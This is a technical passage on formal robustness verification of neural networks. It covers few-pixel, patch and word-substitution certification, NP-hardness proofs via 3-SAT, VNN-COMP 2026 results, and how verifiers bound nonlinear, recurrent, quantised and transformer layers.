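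In a network with ReLUs, computing the final minimum exactly does not recover the precision lost in the relaxation. Suppose ten pixels, originally 0, may range from −1 to 1, and each feeds its own neuron, ReLU(xᵢ). If only one pixel may change, the ten outputs add up to at most 1. But any of the ten could be the one that changes, so all ten neurons are unstable and each gets the upper line 0.5xᵢ + 0.5, which gives a bound of 5.5 on the sum. Fixing which pixel changes makes the other nine neurons exact and lowers the bound to 1.

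A CIFAR-10 network was robust to any one-pixel change on 61 of the first 100 test images, but the ℓ0 bound alone was not enough to prove this for any of them. On MNIST, results ranged from 94 of 97 robust images for a fully connected network to none of 94 for a large convolutional one.

The ℓ0 bound is more useful inside a covering. When CoVerD checks a block of 100 pixels as a box, it allows all 100 to change, although the claim being checked allows at most k to change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box bound with the ℓ0 bound for each block, which let them prove larger blocks robust. On CoVerD's hardest robustness benchmarks, which use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), this made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Das and colleagues save a little more time by reusing parts of the proof for one pixel set in the proofs for others.

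### FocusBranch: letting some changes fall outside the block

In CoVerD, each block must contain all the changed pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Each case in its verifier has a focus set F and a level j, and covers the images with at most k − j changed pixels outside F.

For example, suppose an image has eight pixels, four may change, F is {1, 3, 7, 8} and the level is 2. This case includes changing pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only two of them lie outside F, but not 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three do. FocusBranch bounds a linear function over the case by taking the j largest decreases inside F and then the k − j largest among all remaining pixels.

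If the bound does not prove the case, FocusBranch splits it in one of two ways:

- If F has more than j pixels, smaller blocks replace it, chosen so that every set of j pixels from F lies inside one of them. The level stays the same. The case above becomes {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, all at level 2.
- If F has exactly j pixels, FocusBranch creates one new case for each pixel outside F, adds that pixel to the focus set and raises the level by one. From {1, 3} at level 2 come six cases at level 3, such as {1, 3, 5}.

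When F has k pixels and the level is also k, no further split is possible, and a mixed-integer solver decides the case.

For the proof to be exhaustive, every image in the old case must belong to at least one new case. In the first kind of split, if at least j of an image's changed pixels lie in F, some block contains j of them, which leaves at most k − j changed pixels outside that block. If fewer than j lie in F, some block contains all of them, so no more changed pixels lie outside the block than lay outside F. The image belongs to a new case either way. In the second kind of split, if a changed pixel v lies outside F, the case that adds v to F has one fewer changed pixel outside its focus set, as the higher level requires. If no changed pixel lies outside F, the image belongs to every new case.

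The new cases also include nothing outside the old case. A smaller focus set at the same level only tightens the condition, and adding one pixel while raising the level allows at most the same number of changes outside the old F. The union of the new cases therefore equals the old case.

Proofs at low levels can save a lot of work. With five changes allowed in a 784-pixel image, a level 1 proof, which has one pixel in focus, covers all 15.5 billion sets of five pixels that include that pixel. FocusBranch also skips any case covered by one it has already proved, so it needs to check {1, 3, 5} at level 3 only if {1, 3}, {1, 5} and {3, 5} have all failed at level 2. Before it begins, it samples cases at every level to estimate which starting level will be fastest. Starting at level k reproduces CoVerD with the ℓ0 bound.

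Deng and colleagues compared the three verifiers on 11 networks, with five changed pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image. They left out images with known adversarial examples.

| Verifier | Fully connected networks (421 images) | Convolutional networks (319 images) |
|---|---|---|
| CoVerD | 1 | 99 |
| CoVerD with the ℓ0 bound | 179 | 196 |
| FocusBranch | 367 | 274 |

FocusBranch's successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds on the fully connected networks and 151 seconds on the convolutional ones. Across all the experiments, it proved over 98% of images robust to changes in three or four pixels, 87% to changes in five and 57% to changes in six. On the smallest network, with 384 neurons, the average proof time rose from 0.5 seconds at four pixels to 5.4 at five and 53.5 at six. Only 7% of the proofs needed the mixed-integer solver.

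Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from processing many cases together on the GPU, which CoVerD cannot do. Deng and colleagues turned off all parallel processing and repeated the comparison, mostly at five and six pixels. FocusBranch still proved 292 images robust on the fully connected networks, compared with 197 for CoVerD with the ℓ0 bound. On the convolutional networks, it proved 140, compared with CoVerD's 155. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small area of the image, so a few changes allowed anywhere can affect it almost as much as changing every pixel. Low levels therefore give loose bounds on these networks, and FocusBranch nearly always starts at level k. The choice of fully connected networks also helped FocusBranch, because five of the six had been trained to resist few-pixel changes.

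Deng and colleagues excluded auto_LiRPA, a widely used bound-propagation library, because it reported proofs of robustness for images with known adversarial examples. The mathematics was sound, but the code was written for inputs between 0 and 1, and some networks take rescaled inputs.

### Patches

A rectangular patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, has few possible positions. A 5 × 5 patch fits into a 28 × 28 image in 24 × 24 = 576 places, whereas there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose any 25 pixels. A verifier can therefore check one box per position. Larger blocks reduce the number of boxes here too, since a 6 × 6 square contains four positions of the patch, and 144 such squares cover all 576. But each box has at least 25 free pixels, so the proofs are harder than those for two or three pixels.

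Other defences change the classifier so that counting votes can replace the box proofs. Suppose a model classifies 28 versions of an image, each showing only a vertical strip four pixels wide, and the class with the most votes wins. One strip starts at each of the 28 columns, wrapping around the edge where necessary. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight strips. Each changed vote can move from the leading class to a rival, narrowing the lead by two, so a lead of more than 16 votes guarantees that the patch cannot change the answer. Deng and colleagues note that defences of this kind give strong guarantees but make each prediction much slower.

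### Word substitutions

The number of possible versions of a text is the product of the number of options for each word. If each word in a 100-word review has four permitted substitutes, the review has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, versions. In 2019, Jia and colleagues covered all such versions at once with their boxes around the permitted words.

Such boxes also contain vectors that don't belong to any word. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 0), its only substitute has (0, 1), and the margin is 1.5 minus the sum of the two numbers. Both words give a margin of 0.5, but the box around them also contains (1, 1), where the margin is −0.5, so the proof fails even though substituting the word doesn't change the prediction.

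Limiting the number of word substitutions produces a set much like the ℓ0 set. According to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues handled this case in 2019 by enclosing the set in a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, because they considered computing with the exact hull infeasible. The 2020 paper behind auto_LiRPA used dynamic programming instead. For a linear bound, this method goes through the sentence one word at a time and stores the worst total for each number of substitutions used so far. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of words and the number of options per word, but the method doesn't have to check every combination of options.

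Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bound also applies to text if each word has its own vector, because a word then behaves like a pixel with many colour channels, but they tested it only on images. According to Deng and colleagues, most later guarantees for language models rely on voting or random deletion of words, and direct verification is still difficult because the models are large and nonlinear.

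### Which parts depend on the network

The seven blocks in the toy example would work for any classifier of seven-pixel images, because the covering does not involve the network's weights. Patch positions and lists of substitutes are equally general. Proving each box depends on the network, as any proof by bounds does. Calzone and the original CoVerD use a box verifier as a separate component, so a different verifier could replace it for a different architecture. FocusBranch changes how the verifier computes every neuron's limits, so it only works with verifiers based on linear bounds. All three methods choose their block sizes from samples taken on one network and one image, so they repeat the planning for each new claim.

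The voting argument for patches needs only the model's predictions, so it works with any classifier. But it proves only that the vote is robust. The model's own prediction may still change when it is given the whole patched image.

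## How the cost of a complete proof grows

Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases that a complete verifier has to consider. Better bounds, cuts and clipping make this happen less often but don't rule it out. Complexity theory gives a strong reason to expect that no method will, because deciding robustness claims is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. These theorems concern the worst possible network, so they don't predict how long a verifier will take on a network trained to recognise digits. That time has to be measured, and it varies enormously from one network to the next.

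### From a logic problem to a robustness claim

The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a formula can be true at once. Each clause joins three literals with "or", as in "A or B or not C", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. Checking one assignment of true and false to the variables takes a single pass through the formula, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas.

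3-SAT is NP-complete, so a method that solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length) would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A quick way to translate any 3-SAT formula into a network and a claim about it is enough to show that verification is as hard as 3-SAT.

Katz and colleagues represented true as an input of 1 and false as 0, so the negation of x is 1 − x. If a clause has literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU computes whether it is true:

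$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

If all three literals are 0, the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU is off and the result is 1. The results for all m clauses add up to m exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

This works for inputs of 0 and 1, but a perturbation set usually also contains the values in between. For example, three variables can form eight clauses, one for each pattern of negation. Any assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the formula that requires all eight has no solution. But if all three inputs are 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, every clause returns 1, and the total is 8, which would wrongly indicate that the formula has a solution.

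Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with two more ReLUs per variable. For a small number δ, they compute ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) and require the result to lie between 0 and δ. But an input of 0.5 switches both ReLUs off and gives 0, which the condition allows. Requiring exactly δ would leave only 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified and repaired flaws in the proof, and a later version by Katz and colleagues also fixes this part. The original conclusion was correct despite these flaws.

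A newer construction avoids the problem without any extra conditions. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, uses four ReLUs per clause:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(q_1 - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(q_2 - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(q_3 - \tfrac12)\Big] - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{q_1+q_2+q_3-1}{3}\Big).$$

| Literals | First part | Subtracted | Result |
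|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

A clause adds 1/3 to the total if at least one of its literals is true, and nothing otherwise. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total, so the highest total anywhere in the box is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. An assignment can satisfy at most seven of the eight clauses above, so their highest total is 7/3 instead of 8/3.

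This gives a standard robustness claim. The correct class always scores m/3, and the only other class scores the total. The starting input has every value at 0.5, and each value can change by up to 0.5. The margin there is m/2, so the network classifies that input correctly. At any assignment that satisfies the formula, the margin falls to 0, which makes the claim false. If no assignment satisfies it, the margin never falls below 1/3 and the claim is true. A complete verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

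### Which restrictions make the problem easier

NP-completeness also requires that an adversarial example, once found, is quick to check. Sälzer and Lange also noticed that running the network on it may not be quick, because the input might need an enormous number of digits. They closed this gap in the proof by starting from an activation pattern instead of an input. Given the right pattern, a suitable input of manageable length always exists, and a linear program can find one in polynomial time.

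No known type of certificate is short for every true robustness claim, so a proof may have to go through exponentially many cases even when the verifier makes the best possible choices.

If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the number of activation patterns is also bounded, and verification takes polynomial time however many inputs and weights the network has. The same reasoning applies to networks with many ReLUs if only a few are unstable.

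Limiting the depth does not help in the same way. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases can take only three values (zero, one positive value and one negative value).

Approximating the answer is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves this for the size of the smallest change that produces an adversarial example, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. The proof reduces set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every item, to the problem of finding this size. It assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln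 n of the true one, where n is the number of hidden neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. A fast incomplete verifier may therefore give tight bounds on many networks, but it will be far off on some.

Other kinds of network can be harder still. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks, which compute with low-precision whole numbers, is PSPACE-hard if the claim can refer to individual bits. The class PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange later studied whether a transformer accepts at least one input, of any length. They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every transformer in a commonly studied idealised form. With fixed-precision arithmetic the question can be answered, but in some versions this provably takes more than polynomial time. A local robustness claim concerns an input of fixed length, so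 the impossibility result does not apply to it directly.

### Noise on the weights does not remove the difficulty

The networks in these proofs are artificial, and their difficulty might depend on exact relationships between their weights. The simplex method, for example, takes exponential time on certain contrived linear programs, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that adding a little random noise to the numbers makes it fast on average. If verification behaved the same way, hard networks would be rare.

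Soltanalian proved that noise gives no such guarantee here. In this setting, an adversary chooses a network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noisy values are rounded to a fine grid and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the threshold that the output must not exceed do not change. The theorem rules out any sound and complete verifier whose running time, averaged over the noise, is polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits in its weights and 1/σ for every network the adversary might choose.

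The theorem assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithm with a small chance of error (formally, that NP is not contained in BPP). This assumption is standard, though slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The result already holds at σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, for networks with a single hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden neuron and original weights between −1 and 1.

The proof needs formulas whose answer doesn't change under the noise. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. In the clause network, the highest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second. A threshold halfway between these two values is m/60, or about 0.017m, from each.

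Soltanalian then bounds how far all the noisy weights together can move the output. At σ = 2⁻¹¹, the bound averages at most about 0.009m. The gap and the noise both grow in proportion to m, so the noise does not overtake the gap in larger networks. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below one in 2,900 for the smallest formulas in the proof. One could therefore solve the original problem by building the network, adding noise and running a verifier that is fast on noisy networks.

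This argument fails if only a few clauses separate the two cases. Soltanalian computed how much noise the bound tolerates in networks made of repeated blocks. As the number of blocks rose from one to 128, the tolerable noise stayed near 0.0011 when every block added to the gap, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did.

The theorem concerns the worst network an adversary can choose and does not predict running times on networks trained on real data. Fast methods may still exist for networks with a fixed number of inputs, few unstable neurons, special architectures or large margins produced by training. Noise may also help some verifiers on some networks.

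The result also does not cover robustness to uncertain weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains that the noise is added to the weights once, before verification begins, so the verifier still works with fixed weights. Analogue hardware would require a proof that holds for every combination of weights within a tolerance, which current complete verifiers cannot provide.

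### What makes a particular proof slow

A larger margin lets a verifier use looser bounds. In the two-neuron example, the first linear bound was −0.5, so the verifier had to split. If the correct class scored one point more and the neurons, weights and perturbation set stayed the same, the same calculation would give a bound of 0.5 and prove the claim without splitting.

The perturbation radius affects both the margin and the number of unstable neurons. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test the robustness of an aircraft network. It proved one input robust in 57 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and in 609 seconds at 0.025. At 0.05 the robustness claim was false, and Reluplex found an adversarial example in 24 seconds. A claim that is only just true can be the hardest to prove, since there is no adversarial example to find and almost any looseness in the bounds prevents a proof.

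Verification time can also differ greatly between networks of the same size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST classifiers with the same architecture, and the one with more unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long to verify per image.

Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ. Suppose a neuron is always on, so that it outputs its input z. For any constant c,

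$$z = c + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - z).$$

If c lies inside the range of z, this replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones without changing any output. The tool ReluSplitter also destabilises neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, it rewrites a network into an equivalent one on which the same claim is harder to verify. The 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, used it to make old test problems challenging again. Two verifiers solved all 120 of the resulting problems, but most of the others solved far fewer.

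The competition also included 100 problems made by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. The formulas had up to 100 variables, with between one and five clauses per variable, and half had solutions. Four verifiers solved every problem within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds, although a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments. This is compatible with NP-completeness, which concerns how solving time grows on the hardest formulas, because these formulas were random and of modest size.

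The cost of a proof also depends on the verifier, and a problem that is too slow for one may be routine for another. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years. Each pixel could change by up to 0.012. Of 2,500 robustness problems on MNIST networks with ReLUs, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five CPU-based verifiers, but only 42 by all five. The three GPU-based verifiers overlapped more, with 2,308 problems solved by at least one and 948 by all three.

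On the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, the GPU-based verifiers together solved 2,364 of 2,500 problems, but only 102 of these results were proofs of robustness, and the rest were refutations. A high share of solved problems can therefore be very weak evidence of how well a verifier proves true claims.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the broadest recent comparison of verifiers under common rules. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026, and the organisers ran them on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Each team chose one of three servers. One had 64 cores and no GPU, and the other two had fewer cores and one GPU each. Ten verifiers ran on the server with the newer GPU, an Nvidia A10G with 24 gigabytes of memory.

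Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits should total no more than six hours per benchmark. The results therefore mostly show what a verifier can do in seconds or minutes. Verifiers get no extra points for finishing early. The organisers combine benchmarks of different sizes by giving the verifier with the most points on each benchmark a score of 100 and scaling the others in proportion. The main track has 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

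| Place | Verifier | Score | Claims proved | Claims refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 problems. It had also won the previous year, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* placed NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

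SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs a PGD attack and then α-CROWN without splitting. It refuted 85% as many claims as the winner but proved only 27% as many. Some of this gap arises because SuperSimple entered 17 benchmarks and the winner entered 24. Still, the results suggest that most of the additional work in a leading verifier goes into proofs.

The teams knew the benchmarks in advance and could tune their verifiers to them, so someone running the same software with default settings should expect worse results.

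### Results on four benchmarks

Four of the benchmarks show how poorly a network's size predicts the difficulty of verifying it.

| Benchmark | Networks | Problems | Time limit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 controllers with about 13,000 parameters each | 186 | 116 seconds | 186 |
| TinyImageNet | One image classifier with 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 100 seconds | 178 |
| VGG-16 | One image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 18 |
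| Certified training | Six image classifiers trained to be provably robust | 60 | 6 minutes on average | 38 |

The ACAS Xu problems use the aircraft networks on which Reluplex took 110 hours to prove one property for 41 networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems with a limit of just under two minutes per problem. PyRAT solved more than two dozen of them in about two seconds or less each. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement. The networks also have only five inputs, which suits verifiers that split the input box and bound many pieces at once.

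On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, Vibecheck proved 139 claims, refuted 39 and left 22 undecided. It settled one more claim in total than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's organisers had removed images that plain CROWN could verify, so these results cover harder cases, and the network would do better on an unfiltered sample.

VGG-16 is almost 40 times as large as the TinyImageNet classifier, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The perturbation sets ranged from a change to one pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. Small perturbation sets can leave most neurons stable even in a very large network, so the verifier has few to split. A size of 138 million parameters therefore does not by itself prevent a complete proof, but 18 problems give little idea of how often a proof would succeed on other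 images or at larger radii.

The certified-training benchmark was the hardest of the four, by design. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each network, Kaulen then selected two problems solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN had therefore already failed to solve 18 of the 60 problems. In the competition it solved 38, with 27 proofs and 11 refutations, compared with 42 in Kaulen's preliminary runs, which allowed more time on average. Vibecheck came second with 33.

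### How much time goes into unfinished claims

Kaulen's preliminary runs are a better guide than the competition score to how much computation a complete proof takes, because they cover every test image instead of a selection. The six networks were trained with a method that makes proofs easier, so they should need less computation than typical networks.

| Data and radius | Network | Timeouts in 10,000 claims | Share |
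|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 658 | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 1,433 | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 134 | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 132 | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 236 | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 401 | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of 60,000 claims, or about 5%, were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. The time spent on these claims alone was

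$$2{,}994 \times 1{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 2{,}994{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 832 \text{ hours},$$

or nearly five weeks of continuous running on one machine. Raising the limit to 10,000 seconds would settle some of them, but each one that remained undecided would then use almost three hours.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger radius, 8/255, had far fewer timeouts. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a larger radius makes proofs slower, because that finding compared different radii on the same network, whereas each of these networks was trained for its own radius. Training for 8/255 probably leaves fewer neurons unstable. These networks also misclassify over 40% of the unaltered images, compared with about 15% for the others, and a misclassified image is already a counterexample, so no search is needed.

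Width had no consistent effect either. At 2/255 the wide CIFAR-10 network had more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one, but at 8/255 the two had almost the same number. A trial run on a sample of the claims to be verified would give an engineer a better estimate of the computation a new network needs than its number of parameters would.

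## What each architecture requires of the verifier

Most of the running times above come from ReLU networks. Other architectures use other operations, and the verifier needs a sound bounding rule for each one. A complete verifier also needs a way to divide each operation into finitely many cases that it can solve exactly.

The rules also depend on how the verifier describes regions, so multiplication needs separate rules for intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) adds that each new kind of property may need custom operations.

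### ReLU and max-pooling

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves a linear function on each side. Max-pooling, which image classifiers use to shrink a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small group, can also be split into linear cases. Once the verifier has fixed which value is the largest, the output equals that value, so a group of four gives at most four cases.

A verifier without a rule for max-pooling can replace it with ReLUs, because

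$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

Max-pooling over a group of four values can be replaced exactly with three ReLUs, so a verifier that is complete for ReLU networks is also complete for networks with max-pooling. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer, is easier still because after training it only scales and shifts them by fixed amounts, which is a linear operation. These operations are enough for very large image classifiers. VGG-16, the 138-million-parameter network in the 2026 competition, consists of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling.

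### Sigmoid, tanh and other smooth functions

Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so no split makes them linear. Splitting only narrows the range of the neuron's input, which brings the lower and upper bounding lines closer together. The sine function, which some networks for representing images and scenes use, shows the effect clearly. With parallel bounding lines, the gaps are:

| Range of the neuron's input | Gap between the lines |
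|---|---|
| 0 to π | 1.00 |
| 0 to π/2 | 0.21 |
| π/4 to π/2 | 0.07 |

Each further halving eventually cuts the gap to about a quarter of its previous size, but the gap never reaches zero. If the smallest margin is 0.1, the verifier can finish once the gaps of all the neurons together lower its bound by less than 0.1. Any positive margin therefore allows a proof after finitely many splits, but the network's size doesn't limit how many, because the margin can be arbitrarily small.

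If the smallest margin is exactly zero, two classes tie and the claim is false. The bounds then approach zero from below without reaching it, and an attack has to hit the exact input where the tie occurs, so the verifier may run forever. Li and colleagues state that their encoding of smooth functions is likewise complete only when the margin is not zero. They enclose the curve between two staircases instead of two lines. Halving the width of the steps only halves the gap, so the staircases need more pieces than lines would for the same precision.

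*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch and bound to such functions. Its method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN. A ReLU only makes sense to split at zero, but for other functions GenBaB has to choose where to split, and the middle of the range is often a poor choice for a curved function. Before verification starts, GenBaB goes through many possible ranges, finds the split point for each that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines, and stores these points in a table that it can use for every input to the same network.

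The same value can also feed several operations. In an LSTM, a type of network that reads sequences, one stored value goes into both a multiplication and a tanh. Splitting on that value tightens the bounds on both operations, so GenBaB adds up the areas for the two when choosing where to split. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB raised the share of problems verified from 4% to 60%.

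The 2026 competition included networks with a harder mixture of functions: ReLUs, sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. These networks, which have up to 680,000 parameters, predict how to run a power grid and then calculate how far the prediction violates physical limits. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. The best tools therefore settled nearly every problem, even though they were not guaranteed to finish.

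### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a stored state at each step, so any looseness in bounding the update builds up along the sequence. Suppose the update multiplies the state h by 0.9, which a network can compute as either 0.9h or h − 0.1h. With 0.9h, an interval around h shrinks by 10% per step and has almost vanished after 100 steps. With h − 0.1h, a verifier that bounds the two terms separately combines the largest h with the smallest 0.1h, so the interval grows by 10% per step and is about 14,000 times its original width after 100 steps.

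LSTMs and the similar GRUs resemble the second version. The old state affects the new one by several routes, because it also controls the "gates" that set how much of it to keep. Newer models such as Mamba are closer to the first version, because they multiply each number in the state by its own non-negative factor.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured how much the vector for one word could change before the proof failed, with the word up to 1,024 steps before the output. With intervals, the provable change collapsed on the GRU and the LSTM as the distance grew, but not on Mamba or a related model. Zonotopes, which keep some of the connections between values, did only slightly better on the GRU and the LSTM. The change they could prove at 1,024 steps was at least a tenth of the change they could prove for an adjacent word on 24% of documents for the LSTM and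 on none for the GRU. They also became slower with distance, taking 0.09 seconds for one evaluation of the GRU at 16 steps and 8.3 seconds at 1,024.

### Binarised and quantised networks

In a binarised network, the weights are −1 or 1, and each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. The jump at zero is a problem for bound propagation. If a ReLU's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01. A binarised neuron with the same input bounds can output either −1 or 1, so tightening the bounds does not narrow the output range until they exclude zero.

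Splitting, on the other hand, turns the neuron into a constant. If the inputs are also −1 or 1, the neuron only counts how many of them match its weights. Suppose the weights are 1, −1 and 1. Let A mean that the first input is 1, B that the second is −1, and C that the third is 1. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of these statements are true:

$$(A \lor B) \land (A \lor C) \land (B \lor C).$$

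The whole network then becomes a logical formula, which a SAT solver can search for an adversarial example. The solver looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies the formula. The method is complete because there are finitely many combinations. Narodytska and colleagues introduced this encoding in 2018. Jia and Rinard later extended a SAT solver to handle conditions of the form "at least k of n" without translating them into many small clauses. The first layer usually receives ordinary pixel values, so it needs a separate encoding.

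The 2026 competition tested general-purpose verifiers on three binarised networks that recognise traffic signs. The networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, nearly all of them binary. The benchmark uses three images per network and five perturbation sizes per image, which gives 45 robustness claims. No tool proved any of the claims, but α,β-CROWN refuted 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one.

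The refutations leave at most nine of the 45 claims that could be true, so the absence of proofs is less striking than it first appears. None of the 13 entrants was a SAT-based verifier built for binarised networks, so the result also provides little evidence about that approach. But it shows that a tool can accept an architecture, and even find many adversarial examples for it, without being able to prove any of the claims.

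Quantised networks compute with low-precision whole numbers, often 8-bit, and round the result of each layer. A verifier can soundly assume that rounding changes a value by at most 0.5. This rule is simple and quick to apply, but the possible errors add up from layer to layer. An exact encoding treats each of the 256 possible values of an 8-bit number as a separate case. Li and colleagues' logarithmic encoding reduces the number of binary variables per neuron from 256 to 8, although it saved nothing over the standard encoding for ReLUs.

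Some tools cover only part of quantisation. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of NNV, the star-set verifier from Vanderbilt University. NNV3 can represent rounding error as an interval around each weight. In a test on an MNIST network, the weights in one layer could vary by about as much as 8-bit rounding would change them. NNV3 proved the classification of 69 out of 100 images, while an earlier method proved 13. NNV3 does not model the rounded arithmetic that a quantised network uses when it runs, so these proofs do not fully cover the quantised network.

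### Attention, softmax and layer normalisation

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, combine several operations that are hard to bound. An attention layer scores each pair of input positions by taking the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the input. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors.

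The product of two unknown numbers is not linear on any region where both can vary. Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1. At x = y = 0.5 the product is 0.25, but the tightest linear constraints allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Halving both ranges gives four smaller boxes, and the widest gap in each is 0.125 instead of 0.5. Further splitting shrinks the gap but, as with sigmoid, never closes it.

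Softmax involves exponentials and a division, and the weights it produces add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately does not use this fact, so its range for the weighted average can be too wide. For example, if two positions have scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If the value at both positions is 5, the average is always 5, but the verifier gets a range from 1.2 to 8.8.

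According to Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, ordinary zonotopes are not expressive enough to handle softmax precisely. Hybrid constrained zonotopes can represent more complicated shapes, but existing implementations compute bounds with a mixed-integer solver, whose running time grows exponentially. Winninger et al. use Lagrangian duality to look for a faster method.

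Layer normalisation divides each number in a vector by the standard deviation of the whole vector. Every output therefore depends on every input, and the verifier's bounds on the outputs become very wide if the standard deviation can come close to zero. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark avoids this problem by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training.

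They also made the two networks very small, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each of the benchmark's 200 claims allows every pixel to change by 1/255 and has a limit of 100 seconds. The designers removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a basic CROWN-style method could verify.

| Verifier | Transformer claims proved, out of 200 |
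|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

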